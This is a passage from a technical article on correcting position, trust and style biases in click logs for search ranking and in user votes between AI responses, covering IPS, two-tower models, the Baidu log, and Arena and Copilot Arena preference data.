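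Changing the weights can't solve the problem, because the right weight depends on the result's relevance, which the developer is trying to find out. A completely irrelevant result would get 600 clicks in first place and 100 in second, so a click in second place would have to count six times as much to make the totals equal. A completely relevant result would get 1,000 clicks in first place and 500 in second, so a click in second place should count only twice as much.

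The solution is to reverse the line by subtracting the offset and then dividing by the slope, which Vardasbi and colleagues call an affine correction:

estimated relevance = (*c* − *β*) / *α*

This gives (0.76 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.4 for A and (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.6 for B, both correct. In the log, a click on A counts as (1 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 1 and a missing click counts as −0.6 / 0.4 = −1.5, so A's 760 clicks and 240 missing clicks add up to 760 − 360 = 400. Unlike in IPS, a result in a trusted position loses credit whenever users don't click on it. If users never click on irrelevant results, the offset is zero and the formula becomes ordinary IPS.

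Vardasbi and colleagues tested the correction only on simulated clicks, using human ratings from two public datasets of about 30,000 queries each. They based the amount of trust on estimates from real users. When position bias was mild and the correction used the true slopes and offsets, the ranker performed almost as well as one trained directly on the ratings. It beat the IPS methods in every setting once it had more than a million clicks, but with little data it was no better and sometimes slightly worse. Using estimated slopes and offsets reduced its performance a little.

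An error in the offset can undo the correction. If a developer believes that the offset for first place is 0.5 when it is really 0.6, A's estimated relevance becomes (0.76 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.65, and A overtakes B again. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, show that such errors persist even with unlimited data. They also point out that estimating the offsets accurately requires good estimates of relevance, and vice versa.

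Their alternative takes results that users are equally likely to examine, such as everything in third place, and splits them by click rate into a high cluster and a low one, which it treats as the relevant and irrelevant results. It doesn't use offsets or slopes. In experiments with simulated clicks, it did better than the affine correction in some settings and about as well in others. However, it needs enough views of the same result for the same query to give a meaningful click rate. IPS doesn't, which is one of its main advantages.

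### The price in variance

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in any particular log. If users examine a position only 2% of the time, each click there is weighted by 50. A result in that position with a relevance of 0.5 should get about 10 clicks in 1,000 page views, for a weighted total of 500. By chance, it could easily get 4 clicks or 16, for a total of 200 or 800. In a position that everyone examines, the total would usually fall between about 470 and 530.

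The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity and so limits the weights. With a minimum of 0.1, each click in the example counts 10 times instead of 50. The total then usually falls between 40 and 160, which is much steadier but far below the true value of 500. Clipping reduces variance but adds some bias, and a minimum of 1 would remove the correction entirely.

In Joachims and colleagues' simulations, a ranker trained on raw clicks did better than unclipped IPS when there were few clicks, and clipping reduced IPS's disadvantage. Overestimating the propensities at lower ranks, which weakens the correction, still gave better results than ignoring the bias, while underestimating them could do harm. A weaker correction is therefore safer when the propensities are uncertain.

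Doubly robust estimators limit the damage from clipping by starting with a prediction. A model predicts each result's relevance from its features, and the clicks then correct the prediction. The standard version needs to know which people received the treatment under study, which for position bias means which users examined the result. Since clicks don't reveal this, Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, uses the expected examination at each rank instead. If *m* is the predicted relevance, a simplified version of the formula is

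estimate = *m* + (*c* − *p* × *m*) / *p*

The product *p* × *m* is the click rate that the prediction implies, so the estimate changes only when the real click rate differs from it. If a result always appears at the same rank, *m* cancels out and leaves ordinary IPS, unless the propensity is clipped. Suppose the model predicts a relevance of 0.45 for the result that users examine 2% of the time. The real click rate is 0.01 and the implied one is 0.009. Dividing the difference by the minimum propensity of 0.1 gives 0.01, and adding this to the prediction gives an average estimate of 0.46. This is much closer to the true 0.5 than the 0.1 from clipped IPS.

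Oosterhuis reports that a doubly robust estimator produced better rankings than earlier methods. In their general form, doubly robust estimators are right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. This protection is weaker for clicks because the formula compares the actual clicks with an assumed examination rate. An error in that rate can make the estimate wrong on average even if the prediction is perfect.

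### Results that users never see

Weighting clicks cannot correct for results that users have no chance to examine, because those results have no clicks to weight. This is common when a product shows only the top few results. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, treat this as a separate problem from position bias, because the logging policy (here, the old ranker) determines which results are shown as well as their order.

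The policy-aware correction works if the logging policy varies the results it shows. Suppose a page has a relevance of 0.6 but makes the top five in only 10% of searches, always in a position that users examine half the time. In 1,000 searches, the page appears 100 times, 50 users examine it, and 30 click. Ordinary inverse propensity scoring corrects only for the position, so each click counts twice and the total is 60. The policy-aware version also corrects for the 10% chance of appearing, which lowers the propensity from 0.5 to 0.05. Each click then counts 20 times, and the total is 600, which is correct for a relevance of 0.6 over 1,000 searches.

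In experiments with simulated clicks, a ranker trained this way on feedback from only the top five results did as well as one trained on feedback from complete lists. But the developer has to know how likely the logging policy was to show each result, which ordinary IPS doesn't require. Every relevant result must also have some chance of appearing. If the policy always shows the same five results, the log contains no information about whether users would have preferred any other result.

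## Where do these corrections fail?

The proofs behind counterfactual corrections rest on assumptions about how users click and what the log contains. Researchers have found some kinds of click behaviour that the corrections can't handle and some logs that don't contain enough information for them to work. The corrections also performed disappointingly in tests on a very large log from a real search engine.

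### What "unbiased" means

*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) shows which kinds of click behaviour allow an unbiased correction, one whose estimate of each result's relevance is right on average.

Almost all counterfactual corrections have the same form. Each time a result appears, the correction records one number if the user clicks and another if the user doesn't (in IPS, one over the propensity and zero), and the estimate is the average of these numbers. If *P* is the probability of a click, *a* is the number for a click and *b* is the number for a missing click, then

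average estimate = *Pa* + (1 − *P*)*b* = *b* + *P*(*a* − *b*)

This is a straight line in *P*, so the estimate can equal relevance only if the click probability is also a straight-line function of relevance. The affine correction for trust bias already covers that case, and no other choice of numbers can correct the remaining cases.

Corrections that assume a result's chance of being chosen rises linearly with its relevance fail for some plausible user behaviour. Suppose users read every result on the page and then pick one, with a probability equal to its relevance divided by the total relevance of the page. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two results. If the other results have a total relevance of 0.5, a result with relevance 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 is chosen 17%, 50% or 64% of the time, respectively. A linear correction that is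 right for the lowest and highest of these relevances gives the middle one as 0.66 instead of 0.5.

Clicks still rank the results on any one page correctly, because each result's relevance is divided by the same total. But comparing clicks across pages can lead to errors. A result with relevance 0.6 gets 30% of the choices if its rivals' relevance totals 1.4, while a result with relevance 0.5 gets 50% if its rivals' relevance totals 0.5. The cascade model doesn't have this problem, because the chance that a user reaches a result depends only on the results above it.

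Oosterhuis also found that the assumptions of pairwise debiasing, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019, rule out the bias it is meant to correct. The method assumes that at each rank, the click rate is a fixed multiple of relevance and the non-click rate is a fixed multiple of irrelevance. Suppose the click rate in third place is half the relevance. A result with relevance 0.8 then goes unclicked 60% of the time, three times its irrelevance of 0.2. A result with relevance 0.4 goes unclicked 80% of the time, only about 1.3 times its irrelevance of 0.6. Both multiples can be fixed only if both equal one, in which case there is no bias. Hu and colleagues reported good results in a real product, but the theory can't explain them.

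Researchers usually prove that a method is unbiased without clipping, then run their experiments with clipping, which makes it biased. Oosterhuis recommends that the field call its methods "debiased" or "click-based" rather than "unbiased".

Click models avoid the straight-line limit because they fit a full model of user behaviour to the log. But they aren't guaranteed to work in general either, because several such models may fit the log equally well.

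### When the old ranker was already good

A popular kind of click model in industry is the two-tower model, which researchers have applied to products at YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex. It consists of two neural networks, or towers. One predicts relevance from the content of the query and the result, and the other predicts the effect of position. Their outputs are added to predict clicks:

log-odds of a click = position score + relevance score

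Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, with 0 meaning 50%, −1 meaning 27% and +1 meaning 73%. After training, the developer discards the position tower and ranks results by their relevance scores.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank*, argue that a good logging policy undermines this method. If the old ranker put relevant results first, position and relevance vary together, so the model can use position as a shortcut for predicting clicks. Position is also much easier to learn from than a page's text. If the old ranker were perfect, the position tower could explain all the clicks and the relevance tower could be useless. The researchers call this confounding, because a result's true relevance affects both its position and its clicks.

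A log with two ranks shows the difficulty. Suppose result X always appears first and gets clicks 50% of the time, while result Y always appears second and gets clicks 27% of the time. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Score for first place | Score for second place | Relevance score of X | Relevance score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y are equally relevant | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
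| X is more relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Y is more relevant | 0 | −2 | 0 | +1 |

The relevance scores are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't determine them uniquely. Showing Y in first place to some users would settle the question. If they clicked on it 50% of the time, X and Y would be equally relevant.

Not every result has to appear at every rank. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, give the exact condition for click models that separate position from relevance. Draw a link between two ranks whenever the same result has appeared at both. Relevance is recoverable if and only if the links connect all the ranks. An example from Oosterhuis's paper shows what happens when they don't. A search engine shows four results in two different orders, with these click rates:

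| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | A, 90% | B, 64% | C, 40% | D, 5% |
| Other order | B, 80% | A, 72% | D, 20% | C, 10% |

If everyone examines first place, A has a relevance of 0.9 and B of 0.8, and users examine second place 80% of the time. The log also shows that C is twice as relevant as D, but not how C compares with A, because no result has moved between the top two places and the bottom two. If users examine third place 40% of the time, C has a relevance of 1 and should rank first. If they examine it 80% of the time, C has a relevance of 0.5 and should rank below A and B.

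*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that position effects can be estimated from similar results at different ranks, instead of identical ones. If two nearly identical hotel pages appear at ranks two and five, a model that predicts relevance from their content must give them nearly the same score, which lets it compare the two ranks. In simulations with a million search sessions, two-tower models of this kind recovered the true position effects even though the old ranker never varied its order. A model with a separate relevance score for each result failed until the researchers added some random orderings.

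Similar results are harder to find when the model uses more information about each one, because fewer match closely. Adding inputs to the position tower causes the same problem, because there are more combinations to connect. For example, five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations.

Hager and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about confounding. Hager's group proved that the old ranker's quality makes no difference if the scores are identifiable and the two-tower model can describe users' behaviour perfectly. If the model can't, however, the old ranker can make the errors worse. For example, the old ranker might have favoured reputable websites using a reputation score that the new model doesn't have. Users click on these sites more often, but because the sites are usually in first place, the new model attributes the extra clicks to position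 and scores the sites too low.

This may explain some of the earlier results. Zhang and colleagues simulated a strong previous ranker by sorting results according to experts' ratings, which the new model's inputs can't fully predict. The simulated ranker therefore had information the new model lacked, as with the reputation score. When Hager and colleagues replaced it with a ranker trained on the same inputs as the new model, the damage shrank considerably. They also found that the distortion was just as strong when a simulated ranker put the worst results first, so the cause is uneven placement rather than good ranking.

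Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies for confounding. One randomly switches off the position tower's output during training so that the model can't depend on it. The other, called gradient reversal, trains the position tower to become worse at predicting relevance. In a four-week test on a popular web store, gradient reversal produced significantly more clicks than an ordinary two-tower model. This is good evidence that it helped the store, but not that it did so by reducing confounding.

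Hager and colleagues weight each example by the inverse of how often that result appeared at that rank. In their simulations, this removed the old ranker's influence but not the errors the model would have made anyway, and it had no effect when each result always appeared at the same rank. They recommend fixing the model before applying the weights. However, giving the model more information makes it more accurate but also reduces the overlap between ranks that the weighting depends on.

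### Learning by changing the results

Randomly varying the order of results provides the missing links between ranks and spreads items more evenly across positions. Online learning to rank does this continuously. The system shows slightly different rankings, infers preferences from the clicks, and updates after each search. It needs no estimate of how often users examine each rank, but some users will see worse results while it learns.

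Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *To Model or to Intervene*, compared an online method with two counterfactual ones. They used a Yahoo dataset with expert ratings and simulated a million searches for each of ten types of user behaviour. The counterfactual methods received the correct propensities, an advantage they wouldn't have in practice.

| Simulated conditions | What happened |
|---|---|
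| Little noise, moderate position bias, all results visible | The better counterfactual method won |
| Clicks almost random | Counterfactual methods fell below the original ranker, and the online method improved on it |
| Strong position bias (1% of users examine tenth place) | The online method won |
| Only the top ten results visible | The online method won |

In the almost random condition (second row), users clicked on 40% of the irrelevant results they examined and 60% of the most relevant ones. These rates were the same at every rank, so the theoretical guarantee for IPS still applied. But the guarantee is only that IPS succeeds with enough data, and a million searches were not enough. A developer could therefore do everything correctly and still end up with a worse search engine.

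At first, the online method's rankings were worse than the original ranker's. They became better after about 1,000 searches with ideal users, 2,000 with moderately noisy ones and 21,000 with almost random ones. Contrary to expectations, the online method needed at least as much data as the counterfactual methods to reach the same quality.

As a compromise, Jagerman and colleagues also deployed the counterfactual ranker every 200,000 searches and collected new clicks from it. This helped substantially when only the top ten results were visible, because each new ranker showed some results that the previous one had hidden. When clicks were almost random, it made the rankings worse, because each new ranker was trained on clicks collected with a bad one.

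Zhuang, Qiao and Zuccon (2022) later combined the two approaches in *Reinforcement Online Learning to Rank with Unbiased Reward Shaping*, adding propensity weights for both clicked and unclicked results to an online method. Their method matched the best existing online methods on standard datasets with fewer searches.

### The Baidu test

Most of the evidence for counterfactual corrections comes from simulated clicks. In 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu released a log of over 1.2 billion real search sessions, which allowed a more realistic test. The log came with a separate set of 397,572 query-result pairs that experts had rated for relevance from 0 to 4. Zou and colleagues, who released the data, tried four corrections and found that none clearly beat training on raw clicks.

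Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected problems with that first test. The test used position-bias figures built into a software package instead of estimating them from Baidu's log. Over 20% of the logged results were placeholders, such as a box showing what other people had searched for. All the trained rankers did worse than random ordering.

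The researchers removed the placeholders, estimated the position bias properly and trained new rankers on about 1.8 million sessions. They compared six corrected methods with three uncorrected ones. The table shows each ranker's discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which measures how well its top ten results matched the experts' ratings, with more weight on results near the top. Random order scores 6.69.

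| Type of training | Raw clicks | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (each result separately) | 7.55 | IPS 7.44, two-tower 7.64, regression-based EM 7.66 |
| Listwise (all results on a page together) | 7.84 | IPS 7.89, dual learning 7.89 |
| LambdaRank (pairs, with more weight near the top) | 8.23 | Pairwise debiasing 8.22 |

The type of training mattered far more than the correction. These rankers used text representations from a language model that the researchers had trained on Baidu's clicks, and the pattern was broadly similar with other inputs. Applying the corrections while training the language model itself changed the results more, but did not reliably improve them. With listwise training, raw clicks scored 8.48, dual learning 7.80 and IPS 7.45.

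The corrections made the pointwise models better at predicting clicks, which suggests that they captured a real position bias. But they didn't reliably produce better rankings by the experts' standards, so better click prediction isn't enough to show that a correction worked. With traditional inputs, such as how well the words of a page match the query, the two-tower model reduced the error in click prediction from 0.247 to 0.228, while its ranking score fell slightly, from 6.76 to 6.70.

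BM25, an even simpler method, beat every model trained on clicks. This word-matching formula from the 1990s scored 9.54 without any training or tuning. One set of rankers included the BM25 score among its inputs, but after training on clicks, they still produced worse rankings than BM25 alone.

de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, checked whether confounding was to blame. They estimated how Baidu's old ranker had ordered results and found that it was better than random, so the conditions for confounding were present. But two proposed remedies, including randomly switching off the position tower's output, lowered the two-tower model's score from 7.62 to 7.49 and 7.43. Raw clicks scored 7.46. The researchers didn't test gradient reversal, the remedy that had worked on the web store.

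A ranker trained on a much smaller set of expert ratings scored 10.95. The comparison favours this ranker because the test used the same kind of ratings. Still, the gap between it and the rankers trained on clicks is many times larger than the difference between any correction and raw clicks.

### Why the corrections helped so little

A shortage of position swaps is one possible explanation. Hager and colleagues consider it unlikely because several ways of estimating position bias gave similar results. However, they suspect that the swaps in Baidu's log were not random. If Baidu moved a result up because of something it knew about the user or the time of day, the result may have been more relevant in its higher position. Methods that depend on these swaps could then produce similar estimates that are all wrong.

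The corrections may also have used too little information about the page. Hager and colleagues used only position, but the log also records the height of each result on the screen and its type, such as text or video. The team that won a 2023 competition on the Baidu data used a two-tower model and reported better rankings when it included such features. This supports the idea that a position-only model is too simple, though the competition didn't require entrants to compare their methods with uncorrected training.

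An average propensity may also hide differences between users. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that people differ in what they search for and in how they examine results. Suppose the people who search for a drug's chemical name are mostly patient specialists, who look further down the page than the average user. IPS with an average propensity then gives too much weight to their clicks on the lower results. The paper proposes propensities that take the user into account, and reports better rankings than existing methods when this bias is present.

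*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much bias remains after a correction, which existing methods can't do. The method estimates how much information about the sources of bias has leaked into the relevance scores, and penalises the model for this leakage during training. On standard ranking benchmarks, it reduced the measured leakage and improved rankings, especially when position and trust bias interacted strongly. The measure covers only the biases the developer has modelled, so it wouldn't reveal an overlooked one.

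None of these improvements would fix a mismatch between the training data and the test. The rankers learned from clicks on the top ten results, but the experts rated results from the top thousand, many of them probably much less relevant. This may partly explain BM25's success. Baidu's top ten results presumably all match the query fairly well, so a ranker can learn little from clicks on them about the value of matching words. Matching words matters a great deal when the list includes pages on other subjects.

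Finally, users and experts may want different things. An expert rates a page in isolation, while a user may have already read similar pages or need something to act on immediately. If so, a correction could recover users' preferences perfectly and still score poorly against the experts' ratings. The Baidu data can't easily separate this explanation from the mismatch in results, because only about 13% of the queries experts rated also appear in the clicks used for training.

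## How do placement and presentation sway choices between AI responses?

Some AI products show two responses to the same prompt and record which one the user picks. These choices suit the Bradley-Terry method of training a reward model, which uses pairwise comparisons. But the choices also depend on where each response appeared and how it looked.

### Two suggestions and two keys

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that collects such choices inside a code editor. When a programmer pauses, two language models each write a completion, and the editor shows one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top completion, pressing Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and continuing to type rejects both. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the code. Over three months, the tool served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models, and 1,642 users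 cast 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions.

Users chose the top completion 86% of the time, although the tool showed the two completions in random order. Because the better completion was equally likely to be in either position, users would have chosen the top one about half the time if position had no effect.

The researchers rejected the idea that users were pressing Tab by reflex, because the median time to choose the top completion was 6 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the bottom one. But 6 seconds is also long enough to read a few lines of code, find them acceptable and never look at the alternative. This explanation has some support, because users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were very similar, as people do when they compare things, while those who chose the top one showed no such pattern.

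The top completion also always had the easier key, so the 86% combines the effects of position and key. The researchers could have separated the two effects by swapping the keys for some users.

Programmers may also expect the first suggestion to be the best. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers use an early version of GitHub Copilot, which could open a pane with up to ten suggestions. One participant believed that Copilot ranked them and that the top one must be the closest to what they wanted. Another studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. The researchers called this anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first piece of information. It resembles the trust bias that search researchers suspected in Google users, but the evidence comes from the remarks and behaviour of a few people.

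### Adding position and style to the model

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a choice from the two responses' scores alone. A developer can add terms for position and style:

log-odds of choosing the first response = *r*(first) − *r*(second) + *b* + *c* × *d*

Here *r* is the score, *b* is the effect of coming first, *d* is the difference between the responses in some feature such as length, and *c* is how strongly that feature affects choices. With several features, each has its own *c* and *d*.

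If two answers are equally good and equally long, everything except *b* drops out. With a position term of 0.4,

P(first chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.60

so people pick the first of two equal answers about 60% of the time. The 86% in Copilot Arena corresponds to a position term of about 1.8.

The developer fits *b* and *c* together with the scores, then uses only the scores, much as with two-tower models in search. Here, the order is random, so good and bad responses come first equally often, and the model can separate the effect of position from that of quality.

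Showing responses in random order helps even if the developer leaves out the position term, but the measured gap between responses still shrinks. If response A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, A should win 60% of the time. With a position effect of 1.8, A wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. A still comes out ahead, but its lead in score appears to be about half its true size. Chi and colleagues' ranking had no position term, and by their estimates the best of the ten models would beat the worst only about 55% of the time. The real differences were probably larger. For a reward model, the size of the gap matters as well as which response ranks higher, because developers often balance the score against a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

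The position term also assumes that coming first has the same effect on everyone. Suppose instead that 72% of users always take the top completion and the other 28% ignore position. The top completion still wins 86% of the time. If 70% of the users who ignore position prefer A to B, the adjusted model correctly ranks A as better but underestimates that share as 62%.

### Length, formatting and tone

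The largest public collection of such votes comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers side by side, and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rank the models.

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style terms to the ranking. They covered an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, the feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their total:

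*d* = (length of first − length of second) / (length of first + length of second)

The division makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. If one answer has 600 tokens and the other has 200, *d* is 0.5. With a *c* of 0.8, length then adds 0.4 to the long answer's log-odds of winning. It would beat an equally good short answer 60% of the time, so a 60% win rate would not count as evidence that it is better.

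Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

In April 2025, Arena extended the adjustment to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify the tone of each reply. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

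Models that write cheerfully may also be better in other ways, so these win rates don't isolate the effect of tone. But positive tone kept a strong advantage in a regression that also estimated each model's strength. A reward model trained on these preferences could therefore learn to score warmth highly, which a policy can then exploit.

A blogger called ascl1u tested how well style alone predicts votes, using eleven measures of length, formatting and tone from about 98,000 Arena battles. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.656. Given one battle that the first answer won and one that it lost, the model would give the first answer a better chance in the battle it won about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

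Arena's votes come from people who visited a website to compare models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from an ordinary chat app, which occasionally interrupted a conversation to offer a second response from another model. Responses 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also favoured responses with more formatting and, unexpectedly, those that loaded more slowly. The table shows how adjusting for each feature changed some models' ranks in September 2025. Models with no clear difference between them share a rank.

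| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote long answers and fell in the rankings when Scale AI adjusted for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text because Scale AI hadn't asked it for formatting, and it rose when Scale AI adjusted for formatting. The unadjusted rankings therefore partly reflected how Scale AI had set up the models.

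The effect of length varies by task. In Copilot Arena, longer completions had a modest advantage. But *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that developers who asked coding questions in a chat preferred shorter explanations. A single length term would average these preferences and be wrong for some tasks.

Mittal and colleagues mainly tested whether language models can predict developers' choices. They gave 13 models, including two reward models, at least 500 pairs from each of three settings: code completion, code editing and chat. Even the best did only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance. In chat, the models that acted as judges tended to pick longer explanations, whereas developers preferred shorter ones. Many judges also had a strong position bias of their own. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 68% of the completions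 where swapping the order didn't change its answer, but on only 56% overall. Order didn't affect the two reward models' choices, but they generally predicted developers' choices no better than the judges did.

Flaws in the developers' votes may partly explain why the models disagreed with them. The completion pairs came from Copilot Arena, where even a perfect judge of code would often disagree with users who simply took the top suggestion. However, when human annotators reviewed 30 of these pairs, the majority agreed with the original user in 83% of cases, so people could apparently see something that the models did not detect. Replacing users with a language-model judge would therefore replace one set of presentation effects with another.

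### Why style is harder to remove than position

A developer can swap the positions of two responses without changing their wording, so any resulting change in users' choices must come from position. The effect of length is harder to isolate, because shortening a response removes content that may have made it good.

Votes alone can't show how much of users' preference for long answers is deserved. Suppose someone asks how to bake bread, and one answer is longer and better than the other because it gives the oven temperature and explains how to tell when the loaf is done. If users choose it, a length term can attribute their choice to length, and the reward model will then give the two answers similar scores. Without a length term, the reward model may learn to prefer padding.

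Estimating a separate strength for each model doesn't solve this. The regression then estimates the effect of length mainly from battles between the same two models. If one of them wins more often on the prompts where it writes more, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, even though the model may write more on those prompts because it has more useful things to say. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

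Loading time raises the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) reasons before it answers, so it is slower. Scale AI found that this kind of reasoning helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones. Adjusting for loading time alone lowered the model from second place to seventh. The adjustment may have removed an unfair advantage, but it may also have removed credit for better answers.

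A developer could measure the effect of formatting in an experiment by showing the same text to some users with headers and bold type and to others without, then comparing their votes. The developer would still have to decide whether that effect is a bias. Headers may help someone find a step in a long set of instructions, in which case the formatted version is more useful. The right adjustment depends on what the reward model is supposed to reward.

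According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still extends the Bradley-Terry model to control for style, and counts only votes that users cast before they learn the models' names. But in August 2025 it went back to the Bradley-Terry model without style control for its ranking of search assistants, after finding that style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, users favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect.

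The left-side term is a straightforward correction if Arena assigns the sides at random. The organisation term is more debatable, because a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a related model started. This is an unfair advantage if the aim is to rank models in general, but part of the reply's quality if the aim is to choose the best next reply in that conversation.

### When there is only one response

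Most assistants show one response at a time, so the order of responses can't bias users. Other conditions, such as a bad mood or a slow connection, still affect what users do and are harder to correct for. They largely cancel out when a user compares two responses, because they affect both, but they affect the label directly when a user judges only one.

Latency, or how long a response takes to arrive, can sway users' choices. Chi and colleagues found that the longer a pair of completions took, the less likely programmers were to accept either one. The researchers began choosing faster pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Slower pairs also came from different models than faster pairs did, so the wait may not explain the whole decline. Still, a delay could reduce acceptance because a programmer may have already typed the next line by the time a suggestion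 arrives.

A reward model usually receives only the text, but it can still learn from latency indirectly because long suggestions take longer to generate. If users reject them for arriving late, the reward model may learn to give long suggestions low scores. The company may then train its policy to write short suggestions instead of buying faster hardware, which would reduce the delay.

The evidence on whether people prefer the faster of two responses is mixed. In Chi and colleagues' data, slower completions did slightly worse, although the estimate was also consistent with no effect. Impatience can't easily explain even that small difference, because the editor showed both completions together once both were ready. In Scale AI's app, users watched both responses load and tended to prefer the slower one. Scale AI suggests that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. A wait that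 interrupts someone's typing may also feel different from a wait in a chat, so an adjustment for response speed that works in one product may not work in another.

Users may also see only part of a response. Copilot Arena cut completions off at 20 lines unless the user changed the limit. At that limit, a correct 30-line function would look broken, and a rejection would be weak evidence about the quality of the full code. The training example should therefore contain exactly what the user saw. Users also may not read everything they are shown. One of Barke and colleagues' participants dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Another kept only the first line of a long suggestion, but a simple log of acceptances would count the whole suggestion as a success.

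Button placement also affects whether users give feedback. If the thumbs are below the response, a user who finds the answer in the first paragraph of a long reply may never scroll down to them. A redesign can also change how often people react. Suppose a company releases a new model in the same week that it makes the thumbs-up button more prominent. In the combined log, the new model's responses will have more thumbs-ups, and a reward model may learn to favour the new model's style even if its responses are no better. The company could avoid this by randomly assigning each model's users to one of the two button designs.

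Feedback also depends on the turn at which a user votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examines 140,000 conversations from before and after a redesign in May 2025 that let users continue a conversation after voting. About 70% of the votes were the first in their conversation. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models' scores fell less when the previous winning reply also came from a Gemini model. Some of the apparent difference between models therefore depended on the earlier replies they had to continue from.

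When users rate responses one at a time, a thumbs-down on the eighth reply may be a reaction to a mistake in the third. A developer can account for such effects by adding terms for turn number, button design and latency to a pointwise reward model, then holding them constant when scoring new responses. This works best for conditions that vary independently of the response, as button design does in a randomized test. Latency partly depends on response length, so separating their effects would require something like adding a short random delay for a small share of users, which would make the product slightly worse for them.

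## Who leaves feedback, and what does silence mean?

Most responses from AI assistants get no rating. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers using a coding assistant over nine weeks and found thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports written by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Hearts on Meta's assistant are rarer, at about 0.1%.

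If chance decided which responses got ratings, this scarcity would only add noise. But the ratings are also biased, because selection happens at three levels:

- **Users.** Some people rate often and most never do. If one enthusiast rates 50 answers and 50 other people rate one each, half of the data reflects one person's taste.
- **Conversations.** The same person reacts to some conversations and not others. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in chats where people bond with the assistant, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. Someone who leaves a heart on a birthday poem may never react to a correct spreadsheet formula.
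- **Responses.** Users can rate only what the logging policy produced. If an assistant always answers medical questions with a long list of possible causes, its log can't show whether users would have preferred a short question about their symptoms.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

The statisticians Little and Rubin classify missing data by what its absence depends on. The table applies their categories to ratings.

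| Type | What the chance of a rating depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Pure chance | Every user gives a rating, but a fault deletes half of them at random |
| Missing at random | Only information in the log | Phone users rate half as often as laptop users, but on each device satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate |
| Missing not at random | The unrecorded opinion itself | Delighted users rate more often than mildly satisfied ones |

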